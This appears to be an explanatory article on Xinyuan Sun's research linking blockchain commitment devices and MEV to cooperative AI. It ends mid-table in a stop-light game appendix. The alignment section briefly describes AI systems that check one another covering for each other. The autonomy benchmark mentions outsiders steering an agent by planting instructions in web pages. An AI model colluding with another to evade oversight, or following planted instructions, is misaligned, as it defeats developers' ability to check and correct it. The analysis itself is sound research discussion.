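# Xinyuan Sun on credible commitment devices, from MEV to AI agents

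## Background: commitment devices, program equilibrium and MEV

Xinyuan Sun, who also writes as Xyn Sun and sxysun, is a researcher at Flashbots, an organisation that studies and builds tools for the market in transaction ordering on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. It also runs programs called smart contracts, which no single party can alter or stop. Sun studies commitment, which means restricting one's own choices in a way that others can check. Sun argues that blockchains are machines for making commitments, and that the limits of these machines also explain maximal extractable value (MEV), a much-studied kind of profit on blockchains. Sun also argues that AI agents that make binding deals with one another will run into the same limits.

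Much of the material is slides and working notes. Sun presented the undated slides *MEV and Credible Commitment Devices* at the Columbia CryptoEcon Workshop, and a short summary, *Credible commitment devices, MEV, and coalition formation*, is on the Flashbots forum. Sun also wrote notes on SUAVE, the "Single Unifying Auction for Value Expression", which Flashbots' *SUAVE Protocol Specifications* describe as a platform for building MEV applications. A workshop paper by Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, presented the argument about commitment devices to AI researchers, and Sun's undated slides *Intelligence Beyond Commitment Devices* apply it to AI alignment. Two later works rely on secure hardware. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes the first, TEE_HEE, a social-media agent that Sun built with colleagues and members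 of Nous Research. It went live on 29 October 2024, according to Phala's *Truth of AI Agent*. The second, Schlegel and Sun's *Conditional Recall* (2025), is a paper on agents that can verifiably forget. Sun's undated note *Protocols are Lightcones* proposes a formula for an upper limit on MEV.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a box

Sun's slides begin with a prisoner's dilemma, played once, in which Kim and Don each cooperate or defect. The table lists Kim's payoff first. The 3 and the 0 are conventional values added to complete the example and are not Sun's.

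| | Don cooperates | Don defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kim cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Kim defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Don does, Kim gains 1 by defecting: 3 instead of 2 if Don cooperates, or 1 instead of 0 if Don defects. Don faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

Now suppose Kim can delegate any action to a box, and everybody knows that the box follows its instructions faithfully. Kim instructs it to cooperate if Don cooperates and otherwise to defect. Don can no longer get 3, because that would require defecting while Kim cooperates. Don now gets 2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, and so cooperates. Kim has no reason to choose a simpler instruction. If the box always cooperated, Don would defect and Kim would get 0, and if it always defected, Kim would get 1.

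The box is a commitment device, which Sun says requires both enforcement and common knowledge of that enforcement. Without enforcement, Kim has only made a promise. Once Don has cooperated, Kim does better by breaking it, and Don can work this out in advance. Common knowledge matters because if the box works but Don believes it is an ordinary box, Don defects, the box defects in reply, and both get 1 again.

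Strictly, common knowledge means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This example only requires that Don knows the instruction and trusts the box, and that Kim knows this. The higher levels matter more when both players commit at once, because each must then choose a commitment based on what the other expects.

### Programs that read each other

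Moshe Tennenholtz worked out a two-sided version in 2004, which he called program equilibrium. Each player submits a computer program that receives the text of both programs as input and returns a move. In a blog post on SUAVE, the blockchain company Anoma describes a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

Suppose Kim and Don both submit it. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Don switches to any other program, Kim's program finds that the texts differ and defects. Don then gets 1 if his new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 2. The same reasoning holds for Kim. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is an equilibrium, even without repeated play or reputation. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, and Tennenholtz's construction doesn't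 lead players to the cooperative one, though it makes cooperation stable once they reach it.

It is also brittle. Suppose Don writes the same rule but renames a variable or leaves an extra blank line. Each program would cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but the texts differ, so both defect and each player gets 1. Programs can't in general avoid this by comparing behaviour instead of text, because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike.

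Later researchers found ways around this. Andrew Critch (2019) studied programs that cooperate if a limited search finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Oesterheld and others (2022) later replaced reading code with a single number measuring how similar the two players are.

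All of this assumes that players can read each other's programs and are guaranteed that the programs they read are the ones that run. Schlegel and Sun point out that players may be unable to inspect all of the code, and that its owner may change it after the inspection. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that the approach suits systems whose abilities come from reinforcement learning in large environments rather than from a design people understand. Readable code can also put its owner at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues observe that in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a program that can read its opponent's move in the opponent's code beats it.

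### What conditional commitments can achieve

In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet gave the standard answer to how much players can get from such commitments, in a result they called a commitment folk theorem. In a two-player game where the players can make voluntary commitments that depend on each other's commitments, every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs is the outcome of some equilibrium. A pair is feasible if the players could reach it by some joint lottery over the outcomes of the game, and individually rational if neither player gets less than the other could hold them down to.

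In the table above, either player can hold the other down to 1 by defecting, so the theorem covers every feasible pair of payoffs in which both get at least 1. That includes 2 each, 1 each, and 2.5 for Kim with 1 for Don, which they get on average if a fair coin decides between mutual cooperation and Kim defecting while Don cooperates. Sun's slides state the theorem a little loosely, as reaching anything in the "convex hull of individually rational payoff sets". Applied literally to the four cells of this table, that phrase would cover only the line between 1 each and 2 each. The footnote in the 2023 paper has the usual version.

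The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the players will get. Kim may commit to defecting unless the deal gives Kim 2.5, while Don commits to defecting unless it gives Don 2.5. No outcome gives both of them 2.5, so both defect, which is the result commitment was supposed to prevent, even though both commitments are perfectly enforced. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, treats such incompatible demands as a serious danger for powerful AI systems that can bind themselves. Sun's account of MEV begins with the milder question of who captures the gains when a deal does go through.

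### Commitments about commitments

Kim's instruction to the box depended on what Don does, whereas the programs in Tennenholtz's game depend on what the other player has committed to do. Sun calls these programs higher-order commitments. In the working note *SUAVE, its contracts and higher order commitments*, Quintus Kilbourn gives the example of a prisoner who commits to cooperate if the other prisoner commits to cooperate, and to defect otherwise. The research proposal *Stackelberg Attacks and Miner Extractable Value* makes the same distinction for smart contracts, which can respond to another player's actions and also to the content of that player's strategy, which they can read.

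Kilbourn's commercial example is CoW Swap, a trading service that collects users' orders into batches and lets competing "solvers" propose how to fill them. The outcome of each order depends on the others in its batch, so the users are already playing a commitment game. They have to trust CoW Swap's server to pick the best proposal.

To replace that trust, one program has to verify something about another, and Kilbourn admits that nobody quite knows how. The easiest option is a type check, in which a program accepts only orders that a particular, known function produced. This is workable but rigid, since it excludes any well-behaved program built some other way. It is the same problem as the renamed variable, except that here money is at stake. A general rule would be better, for instance that any contract with a certain property may read a user's private data. Kilbourn suggests two ways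 to get one. Designers could restrict how people write contracts, so that the property holds automatically. Or anyone could submit a proof that a given contract has the property, and the system would then widen that contract's permissions.

### Ethereum as the box

Virgil Griffith saw a blockchain as Kim's box before Sun did, arguing in 2019 that Ethereum could turn non-cooperative games into cooperative ones. Griffith called the technique game warping. In Anoma's retelling, two art thieves each deposit 1,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, in a contract that destroys the deposit of anyone who publishes a message to defect. With the payoffs in the table, defecting always gains exactly 1, so any deposit worth more than 1 is enough to deter it, unless somebody offers a bribe larger than the deposit. The contract also works only if the defection is recorded on the blockchain, and a confession to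 the police is not recorded there automatically.

A few months later, *Computers that make commitments* (2020), an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, made the case to a general audience. Its main example is Bitcoin's cap of 21 million coins. A company could have promised the same cap, but few people would have believed it.

Validators, the participants who propose and confirm Ethereum's blocks, can back a commitment with a deposit, but they will still break it when the profit exceeds the penalty. In *Unbundling PBS*, Barnabé Monnot, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation and a co-author of the 2023 paper, therefore proposed that Ethereum's own rules check whether a validator has kept a commitment, instead of only punishing a breach afterwards. Sun hosted Monnot on the first episode of a whiteboard series where, according to Flashbots' summary, they discussed blockchains as commitment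 devices, the prisoner's dilemma and the folk theorem. The design of SUAVE goes back to Phil Daian, lead author of the 2020 paper *Flash Boys 2.0*, which drew attention to MEV. Daian introduced SUAVE at a conference in Bogotá a few weeks after Ethereum changed its consensus system in September 2022, according to *SUAVE Treasure Map with Bankless, Phil Daian, and Andrew Miller*.

Sun's own contribution here is an abstract description. In *Intelligence Beyond Commitment Devices*, a blockchain is a permissionless credible commitment device (PCCD), "permissionless" because anyone may use it. It has four parts:

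- a state $S$, which records all settled commitments;
- commitment constructors, which determine what kinds of commitment a user can submit;
- a settlement function $F$, which takes the list of submitted commitments and returns a state;
- a blocktime $t$, the time the device needs to collect, settle and announce a round of commitments.

The backup slides fit the prisoner's dilemma into this scheme. The state is a list of the players' moves. The constructors accept either a plain move or a function from moves to moves. If Don submits "cooperate" and Kim submits the function "do what Don does", $F$ applies Kim's function to Don's move and records cooperation for both. If Don submits "defect" instead, $F$ records defection for both.

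The scheme works when one player submits a function and the other a plain move. If both submit "do what the other does", $F$ as Sun describes it has no move to start from. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are consistent with the two functions, so the device needs another rule to choose between them. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) studies games in which players choose such reaction functions instead of moves. It defines a solution using fixed points, which are outcomes that stay the same when every reaction is applied, and proves that an equilibrium exists.

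Sun's slide gives the fourth part as a question, "What about blocktime t?" On Ethereum, $t$ is 12 seconds. Sun treats a commitment as final after that time, and notes that this is exact only on blockchains that finalise every block immediately. Until then, Don's move and Kim's function are held by a mediator, which is whoever collects the commitments, orders them and carries them out.

### MEV and trusted hardware

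MEV usually means the profit available to someone who can choose, insert or reorder the transactions in a block. The initials first stood for "miner extractable value", after the miners who used to assemble Ethereum's blocks. Anoma reproduces a formal version in which $b(p,s)$ is the money that player $p$ holds when the blockchain is in state $s$. The extractable value is the largest increase in $b$ that $p$ can cause with any valid sequence of blocks, and MEV is the extractable value when $p$ proposes the blocks. This maximum is often more than anyone actually takes.

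An example shows how front-running works. An automated exchange holds 100 apple tokens and 100 banana tokens, charges no fee, and sets its prices so that the two quantities always multiply to 10,000. A user sends an order to spend 25 bananas on apples. If the order executed alone, it would raise the exchange's bananas to 125 and lower its apples to 80, so the user would receive 20 apples. A trader who sees the order waiting spends 25 bananas first and takes those 20 apples. The user's order then executes at a worse price and buys only 13.3 apples. The trader sells the 20 apples back for 34.6 bananas, a profit of 9.6 bananas. That profit came entirely from seeing the order early and controlling its place in the queue. The user could have limited the loss by setting a minimum number of apples to accept.

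One defence is to hide waiting orders from the people who process them, and Sun often uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) for this. A TEE is an isolated area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. The hardware can also sign a statement of which code the TEE is running, called a remote attestation, which an outsider can check against the published source. Attackers have extracted secrets from TEEs, for example by timing the processor's memory accesses, so the guarantee depends on the chip and on how carefully the programmers wrote the code.

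## Why Sun treats MEV as a problem of commitment

Kim's box raised the combined payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 2 to 4. Kim and Don shared the gain equally because the box could only choose moves. Sun's slides then allow commitments to include payments, and the two no longer share the gain equally.

### Who captures the gain

Kim now instructs the box to cooperate if Don cooperates and pays Kim 1, and to defect otherwise. If Don accepts, he gets 2 from mutual cooperation and pays Kim 1, which leaves him with 1 and Kim with 3. If he refuses, both defect and he also gets 1. Don is therefore indifferent, and Kim could win him over by asking for slightly less. Sun writes the outcome when Don accepts as (3,1) and compares it to Stackelberg competition, the textbook model of a market where one firm commits before its rival. If Don can use the box too, the outcome is either (3,1) or (1,3),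 depending on who commits first.

Committing first is worth 3 and committing second is worth 1, so both players will pay for the first place. The mediator who runs the box can sell it to them. Sun adds this mediator to the game as a third player, C, and renames Kim and Don A and B. The function $v$ gives the total payoff that each group can get for itself:

- $v(A)=v(B)=1$ and $v(C)=0$;
- $v(AB)=2$, because without the box both players defect;
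- $v(AC)=v(BC)=3$, because a player with the box can impose the (3,1) split;
- $v(ABC)=4$, from mutual cooperation.

A division of the 4 is in the core if no smaller group could do better by leaving. A and C can get 3 without B, so they must receive at least 3 between them, which leaves B at most 1. B and C can also get 3 without A, so A receives at most 1. But A and B can each get 1 alone, so the only division in the core gives 1 to A, 1 to B and 2 to C. C, the mediator, could earn nothing alone but takes the whole gain from cooperation. In Sun's practical version, Kim and Don bid for the box in an auction. Each will bid up to 2, and the winner is left with 1, the same as without the box.

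The Shapley value is another standard way to divide a payoff. It gives each player the average amount they add over all the orders in which the group could assemble. C adds nothing when arriving first, which happens in two of the six orders, and 2 in the other four, for an average of 8/6, or 4/3. A adds 3 when arriving second, right after C, and 1 in the other five orders, which also averages 4/3, and B's average is the same. This equal division is unstable because A and C would get 8/3 between them but could get 3 by leaving.

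The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Setting $v(AC)$ at 3 assumes that whoever has the box can hold the other player down to 1, and the model has only one mediator. Suppose a second, identical mediator D joins, with the same payoffs for the same kinds of group. A and C can now demand 3, and so can B and D, but there is still only 4 to divide, so the core is empty. A and B cannot both impose a (3,1) split on each other, so what one pair can get depends on what the other pair does, which $v$ cannot represent. The model therefore doesn't predict whether competing mediators would cut their prices. In *This is MEV*, a set of slides on the same theory, Sun concedes that the core may not exist when there are too many coalitions across time, and that the proposed remedies depend on enough competition.

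### Extortion and the broad definition

Sun turns the demand for a (3,1) split into a general formula for extortion. One group threatens to make a second group as badly off as it can unless the second group cooperates and hands over the gain. The most the first group can extort is the highest total payoff the two groups could reach together, minus the lowest payoff it can force on the second group, minus what it was already earning. For Kim against Don this is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which raises Kim's payoff from 1 to 3. Sun's slides add a term for the effect of the victims organising themselves, which doesn't matter here because Don is alone. MEV is then the largest amount that any group can extort. Sun says that if forming groups costs nothing, MEV equals the whole surplus available from coordination.

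A working note, also called *This is MEV*, gives an example with two users. Their original outcome gives A 1 and B 9, and another gives A 10 and B 8, which raises the total from 10 to 18. The mediator offers a contract that moves them to the second outcome, takes 9 from A, passes 1 of that to B and keeps 8, so both users end up with what they had originally. The users could write such a contract themselves, but whoever publishes it first keeps the surplus. They therefore race to publish, and the mediator who orders their contracts can charge them for going first.

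The same note raises a problem with assuming that coalitions are free. If players can make side deals at no cost, they must have some other device for making them. They could then move the whole game to that device, and the MEV of the original one would be zero by definition. Sun avoids this by assuming that the side deals happen on the original device, since the mediator of any other device would see the deal and take a share. That may be realistic, but it assumes that every mediator charges as much as it can, and the three-player game doesn't settle whether rival mediators would undercut each other.

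Sun's definition of MEV is also much broader than the usual one. The slides divide it into three parts. "Mafia" value is what one party takes by knowing another's private information, as in front-running. "Moloch" value is what everyone loses through failing to coordinate, and "Monarch" value comes from the mediator's power to decide the outcome. If $W$ is the total welfare of the players, $M$ the mechanism in use, $M^*$ the best possible one and $-M$ the game with no mediator, then

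$$\text{Moloch} = W(M^*) - W(M), \qquad \text{Monarch} = W(M) - W(-M).$$

Moloch value and Monarch value add up to $W(M^*) - W(-M)$, which is 4 − 2 = 2 for Kim and Don whatever the mediator does. The 2 is Moloch value if both defect and Monarch value if both cooperate, even if the mediator gives all of it back to them, as Sun recommends. So MEV equals the surplus from coordination almost by definition, and the equality doesn't show that anyone has extorted anything.

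Sun gave a talk called *This is MEV* (2022) at Devcon, an Ethereum conference where another talk used the ordinary meaning of MEV. Chitra and Angeris (2022), in *Cost of Feudalism*, argued that some MEV makes trading across networks of automated exchanges more efficient. Simple arbitrage shows why this is plausible. If apples cost less on one exchange than on another, a trader buys on the first and sells on the second until the prices match. The trader profits at the expense of whoever was offering the outdated price, but threatens nobody, and later users see more accurate prices. In *Credible commitment devices, MEV, and coalition formation*, Sun says that MEV arises "as a necessity" from the use of commitment devices. This follows almost automatically from the broad definition of MEV, but under the ordinary definition it depends on how much freedom the mediators have and how hard they compete.

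### Mediators who cannot bind themselves

Sun proposes sharing the mediator's takings among the users, but according to the working note, this only works if the mediator is committed to a fixed program. In *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026) study Ethereum, where the mediators have no such commitment. Firms called builders assemble blocks and auction places in them to searchers, traders who look for MEV. Each searcher sends a bundle of transactions with a sealed tip for the builder. The builder can read the winning bundle, copy the strategy and keep the opportunity. A standard protection then cancels the searcher's bundle, so the searcher loses the trade but pays no tip.

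In their model the builder cheats on a share $\varepsilon$ of opportunities and can reproduce a fraction $\gamma$ of the value of each. Suppose an opportunity is worth 100 to a searcher, who would bid 50 if the builder were honest, and the builder could make 74 by copying it. The searcher can still bid 50 and risk being copied, or bid 74, which removes the builder's reason to cheat but leaves the searcher only 26. Bidding 74 is better when $(1-\varepsilon)\times 50$ is less than 26, which happens when the builder cheats more than 48% of the time. Searchers therefore pay the builder more because it might cheat, even when it never does.

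Adadurov and colleagues apply this to 2.2 million transactions from September 2024 to August 2025, worth a total of 168.5 million dollars. They estimate $\gamma$ from the tips. The share of the value that searchers give away tends to level off as opportunities become more valuable, and in the model, that level is the bid that deters copying. The exposed surplus in the last column is the total amount by which a builder's estimated gain from copying exceeds the tip, counting only the transactions where it does.

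| Type of MEV | Transactions | Average tip, % of value | Estimated $\gamma$ | Total tips, million dollars | Exposed surplus, million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich (trading just before and just after a user's order) | 890,967 | 95 | near 1 | 57.8 | 7.3 |
| Arbitrage not tied to a user's order | 915,194 | 67 | 0.74 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Backrun (trading just after a user's order) | 405,701 | 76 | about 0.70 | 18.3 | 5.5 |
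| Liquidation (closing a borrower's failing loan for a reward) | 4,759 | 68 | 0.88 | 7.0 | 12.4 |

The exposed surplus is $49.4 million, nearly half of what builders received in tips. Sandwich attacks contribute little to it because searchers already bid almost everything they earn from them. The liquidation estimate is based on a small and noisy sample.

These figures measure what builders could gain by copying searchers' bundles. The study doesn't observe any builder doing so, and competition among searchers could make tips level off even if searchers didn't fear copying. A forum version of *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* also breaks the total down by builder and attributes $23 million of it to BuilderNet, which runs inside trusted hardware so that its operators can't read the bundles. Almost half of the "exposed" surplus was therefore at a builder that, according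 to the paper, couldn't take it. Searchers gave BuilderNet 12.3% of the value of their trades in tips, the lowest share at any major builder. The authors infer that searchers pay less when they don't have to deter copying. This fits Sun's view that an unbound mediator captures more of the surplus, but searchers choose where to send each trade, so BuilderNet may receive different kinds of trades.

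Reputation could also keep builders honest, since searchers would leave a builder they caught cheating. According to the forum post, if each round of cheating has a 1% chance of detection, the large builder beaverbuild stays honest only if it values a dollar next year at 96 cents or more today. But this calculation compares twelve months of gains from copying, $10.1 million, with one month of tips, $3.74 million. Spreading the gains evenly over the twelve months lowers the threshold to about 59 cents, so reputation may deter cheating more than the post suggests.

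### Harm from committing first

The mediator does not always win. In *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, Daji Landis and Nikolaj Schwartzbach describe an attack by a user on the miner who sells places in a block. The attack relies on what they call absolute commitments, higher-order commitments that nobody can revoke.

Suppose three users want two places, which are worth 8, 10 and 12 to them. Normally the two who value a place most bid just over 8 each, and the miner earns about 16. Now suppose the highest-value user first commits to bid almost nothing if the other two commit to bid even less, and to make the usual bid otherwise. If they agree, the highest-value user gets a place nearly free and the others enter a lottery for the second place. The middle user's expected gain rises from 2 to 5 and the lowest user's from 0 to 4, so both agree, and the miner earns next to nothing. The attack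 would fail if, for example, the lowest value were 3, because the middle user would gain 7 in the ordinary auction and would refuse a lottery worth 5.

Miners could use the same method on users. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) describes a miner who commits to undercutting any other miner that refuses to charge users an even higher fee. The miner can then charge monopoly prices. So a second mediator might not protect Kim and Don if mediators can make commitments against each other.

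Landis and Schwartzbach don't think anyone can carry out these attacks yet. An Ethereum user can't make a fee depend on the state of a contract, and contracts have trouble inspecting one another, though checking for one exact piece of code might be enough. They show in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* that deciding whether a game is safe from such attacks is computationally intractable in general, but feasible for two-player games where players take turns and see every earlier move.

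### Games that finish too quickly

Kim could demand the (3,1) split even if the box settled everything instantly, so a faster device would not have helped Don. Sun's other explanation of MEV is about speed. Sun argues that a device can't coordinate a game that starts and finishes within its blocktime, because it enforces commitments and makes them common knowledge only when the blocktime ends. The mediator's choice of which commitments to include, and in what order, is one such game, so Sun's model leaves the mediator free to act for profit while everyone else is bound.

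Sun's main example is about traders who use an automated exchange when they would do better to trade with each other first. The exchange holds 100 apples and 100 bananas, as in the front-running example. One user wants to sell 25 bananas for apples, and another wants to sell 25 apples for bananas. If they traded directly at one for one, each would receive 25. Instead, both use the exchange. The first user receives 20 apples, and a bot immediately trades 20 apples for 25 bananas, which restores the original price. The second user then receives 20 bananas, and the bot makes the reverse trade again, gaining 5 apples. Each user ends up with 5 fewer pieces of fruit than in a direct trade, and the bot gains 10 in total without front-running anybody. The users had no way to find each other and make a binding deal within the block.

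Sun uses "MEV" for the value that such games destroy or transfer undesirably. The example is convincing about Ethereum's basic design, but it doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable. CoW Swap, the batch-trading service discussed in *SUAVE, its contracts and higher order commitments*, already matches users with each other, though they have to trust a server. People can also bind themselves in advance, since a rule that settled yesterday is common knowledge before today's fast game begins. The device can then punish a breach by taking a deposit, if it gets reliable evidence of the breach. The speed limit still matters for games that nobody foresaw or that leave no such evidence.

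### An upper limit on MEV

In *Protocols are Lightcones*, Sun turns the argument about speed into an inequality. For a group $C$ using a protocol $P$,

$$\text{MEV}_C(P) \le \int_0^{\Delta} W(t)\,\nu_C(t)\,\Lambda(t)\,dt.$$

$\Delta$ is the time between checkpoints, the moments when the protocol makes results common knowledge. The other factors describe the events that are still unsettled at time $t$ and could still change the outcome:

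- width, $W$, is the size of the largest set of these events in which no event has to come before another;
- visibility, $\nu_C$, is the fraction of these events that the group can see, from 0 to 1;
- curvature, $\Lambda$, is the most that a payoff can change when one of these events changes its place.

When the factors are constant, the limit is their product times $\Delta$. Sun's first example is an automated exchange with five unordered events, a visibility of 0.8, a curvature of 50 dollars and a gap of 2 seconds. The limit is therefore 5 × 0.8 × 50 × 2 = 400. If the exchange settles the orders together as a batch, the width falls from 5 to 1 and the limit falls to 80. Batching lowers the most that traders could extract, but if they were extracting only 50 before, it may not have changed the amount they took.

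Other examples reduce one of the remaining factors. Sealing the bids in a sale cuts visibility from 1 to 0.1 and the limit from 400 to 40, and shortening the gap from 60 to 12 seconds cuts the limit from 2,700 to 540. The fifth example, a service that matches orders privately, contains an error. Width falls from 8 to 2 and visibility from 0.9 to 0.1, while curvature stays at 30 and the gap grows from 2 to 2.1 seconds. Those inputs give limits of 432 and 12.6, but Sun prints 172.8 and 7, though the reduction is large either way.

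The proof is only a sketch. In each short interval the group sees at most $\nu_C W$ independent yes-or-no choices, each worth at most $\Lambda$, and adding up the intervals gives the limit. This assumes that the effects of the choices add up and that the width includes all of them. But reversing the order of five events takes ten swaps of neighbours, so if $\Lambda$ is the value of one swap, a width of 5 is too small. The units are also inconsistent, because dollars per change multiplied by seconds give dollar-seconds, unless one of the factors is a rate at which new opportunities appear. Sun calls the results "design-level bounds, not fully specified, closed-form proofs", and they are more useful as a list of things to reduce than as a way to calculate MEV.

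Sun also derives a trilemma. A protocol can't be general-purpose, let people see and respond to unsettled commitments, and guarantee zero MEV all at once. Users of a general-purpose protocol can write commitments whose results depend on their order, and anyone who can see these in time to respond will be able to profit in some situation. This rules out a guarantee of zero MEV, though many uses may still produce none. Sun adds that a protocol for one fixed game can avoid MEV if the game lasts longer than $\Delta$ and nobody can see the unsettled commitments.

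In *Otter*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues present a related design for an exchange that trades only two assets, in batches, and redistributes the surplus. They prove that honest behaviour is the best strategy for users and builders whatever the others do, provided that the underlying blockchain resists censorship and has spare capacity. *Otter* suggests that a single application can escape exposure to MEV under those two conditions, whereas Sun argues that everything built on a general-purpose protocol inherits the protocol's exposure.

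Sun puts the physical lower limit on $\Delta$ at the time light takes to cross the system and return. For a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, that is about 0.085 seconds, roughly 1/140 of Ethereum's 12 seconds. Most of the present delay therefore comes from engineering rather than physics, although two computers in the same building can finish a game in far less than 0.085 seconds.

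## What the argument implies for cooperative AI

In *Intelligence Beyond Commitment Devices*, Sun extends the argument about speed from MEV to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. MEV searchers serve as a rough model of advanced AI. The argument, which Sun calls a "proof sketch", has seven steps:

1. Commitments align and coordinate agents through enforcement and common knowledge of that enforcement.
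2. Commitment devices have a speed limit.
3. People largely know how to align games that last longer than a device needs to act.
4. Intelligence has no speed limit.
5. Intelligent agents will therefore play games that start and finish before a device can react.
6. Many of these fast games have bad outcomes, and their payoffs are linked to those of slower games.
7. There will therefore always be some MEV, or misalignment.

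Sun concludes that MEV games are "exactly same as the AI alignment/coordination game".

### Testing the seven steps

Step 4 is an exaggeration, and Sun concedes on another slide that there are physical limits. The argument only requires agents to be faster than devices, which they are on a blockchain with 12-second blocks. Step 3 is too strong, since Kim and Don can still make incompatible demands and both end up defecting, however long the game lasts.

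Step 5 has a bigger problem, because a rule that settles before a fast game begins can still govern it. Suppose Kim and Don each register a trading program on Monday, and the two programs interact for a millisecond on Tuesday. Nothing has to react on Tuesday, as long as Monday's rules were general enough to cover the game and the registered programs are the ones that run. Some games won't meet these conditions, so step 7 may well be true, but the argument doesn't show how much harm those games do.

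Sun's comparison with alignment depends on defining alignment as choosing desired outcomes, which Sun then equates with coordination. But a model of coordination takes the players' payoffs as given, while alignment researchers also ask whether an AI system has the goals its developers meant to give it. If Kim is an AI system that has learned the wrong goal, the box helps Kim achieve it. Cooperation can even be the failure, because when developers use one AI system to check another, the two can cover for each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs in formal models cooperate more when they know more about each other, and treats this as a collusion risk.

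In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand. Sun also compares taking only the closed box to a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. In both cases an earlier payment depends on a later choice, but the lender doesn't need to predict anything because the blockchain can undo the loan.

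### Four responses and a measure of autonomy

Sun lists four possible responses: slow down intelligence, speed up commitment, find a way to coordinate that has no speed limit, or limit the number of misaligned games. Sun develops only the last in the slides, and proposes privacy as the tool. Fast agents have less to exploit if they can't see what others are about to do.

*Protocols are Lightcones* takes the second response to its extreme in a thought experiment. If every human mind were uploaded to one place where everything settled continuously, MEV would be zero. Sun adds the condition that no physical copies of those people remain, since the copies could play fast games outside the system.

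The same note adapts the upper limit on MEV into a benchmark for an AI agent's autonomy, meaning its ability to stay on course while others try to push it off. The agent is exposed from its first step until it commits to an answer or an action. The four factors in the formula become:

- width, the number of plans, searches and calls to outside tools that are still open;
- visibility, the share of these that an outsider can observe or steer, for example by reading partial outputs or planting instructions in a web page;
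- curvature, how much the result changes if one of them changes slightly;
- delay, the time from the first step to the final commitment.

Suppose a travel-booking agent considers eight flights and an airline can see half of its searches. If the agent narrows the list to four and lets the airline see a tenth of its searches, width times visibility falls from 4 to 0.4. With the other factors unchanged, the limit on what the airline can gain by steering the agent also falls by 90%.

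Sun gives no test results and no procedure for measuring the factors in a real agent. Pausing for human approval worsens the benchmark score by lengthening the delay, even if the pause prevents a bad booking. The benchmark also doesn't assess goals, so an agent with terrible goals that nobody can see or steer would score perfectly. A related formula in the note limits how far someone's behaviour can drift from a "reference policy", but somebody has to choose that policy first.

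### Mediators who cheat

The 2023 paper makes a narrower and more convincing argument. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI agents can work together when their interests partly conflict, and much of it assumes that commitments are credible and mediators are honest. Sun, Davide Crapis, Matt Stephenson, Barnabé Monnot, Thomas Thiery and Jonathan Passerat-Palmbach use the experience of MEV to question both assumptions.

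One of their examples is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 10 and 6, the winner should pay 6. An auctioneer who has read the bids can add a fake one of 9.99, so the winner pays almost 4 more without being able to tell why. Reputation may not prevent this. Sun and colleagues cite the antitrust case over Google's advertising auctions as a warning about trusting one powerful mediator.

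A second problem affects agents that need to know each other's parameters, the numbers that determine how an agent behaves. In a method called LOLA, an agent uses its opponent's parameters to account for how its own behaviour will change what the opponent learns. Owners may refuse to reveal their agents' parameters for commercial reasons and ask a mediator to vouch for them instead. The mediator can then take a bribe to misreport them, at little risk, because no single agent can prove the fraud. Agents could avoid the mediator by inferring each other's parameters from behaviour, but this is less accurate and loses some of the gains from cooperation.

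Even an honest mediator with perfect enforcement can receive false information. Sun and colleagues cite research on users who misreport their preferences to the mediator or to their own agents because it gets them a better deal.

Contracts can also be very one-sided. In earlier experiments with reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, one agent learned to propose contracts that kept nearly all the gains from cooperation for itself, as in Kim's (3,1) split. Sun and colleagues expect deployed agents to fight over who proposes first, for instance by flooding the network so that the mediator never receives their rivals' commitments.

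The paper describes two ways to check that an agent keeps its commitments. The first is a short cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output. The paper cites work from 2022 in which such proofs made small models like GPT-2 take 10 to 20 times as long to run. That figure is now only of historical interest, since current models are much larger and proof methods have changed.

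The second way is to watch for breaches and punish them afterwards, which was the more common approach in 2023 because it needs far less computation. As with validators' deposits on Ethereum, it fails when a single breach is worth more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite an April 2023 incident in which someone exploited this kind of imbalance and caused a $20 million loss.

### The stop-light game

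An appendix to the paper works through a game in which two drivers meet at a crossing. Each can go fast, proceed with caution or stop. The drivers are interchangeable, so six combinations cover every case.

| What the drivers do | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both go fast | 0 each |
| One goes fast, the other uses caution | 3 for the fast driver, 1 for the cautious one |
| One goes fast, the other stops | 7 for the fast driver, 2 for the one who stops |
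| Both use caution | 2.1 each |
| One uses caution, the other stops | 6 for the cautious driver, 2 for the one who stops |
| Both stop | 4 each |

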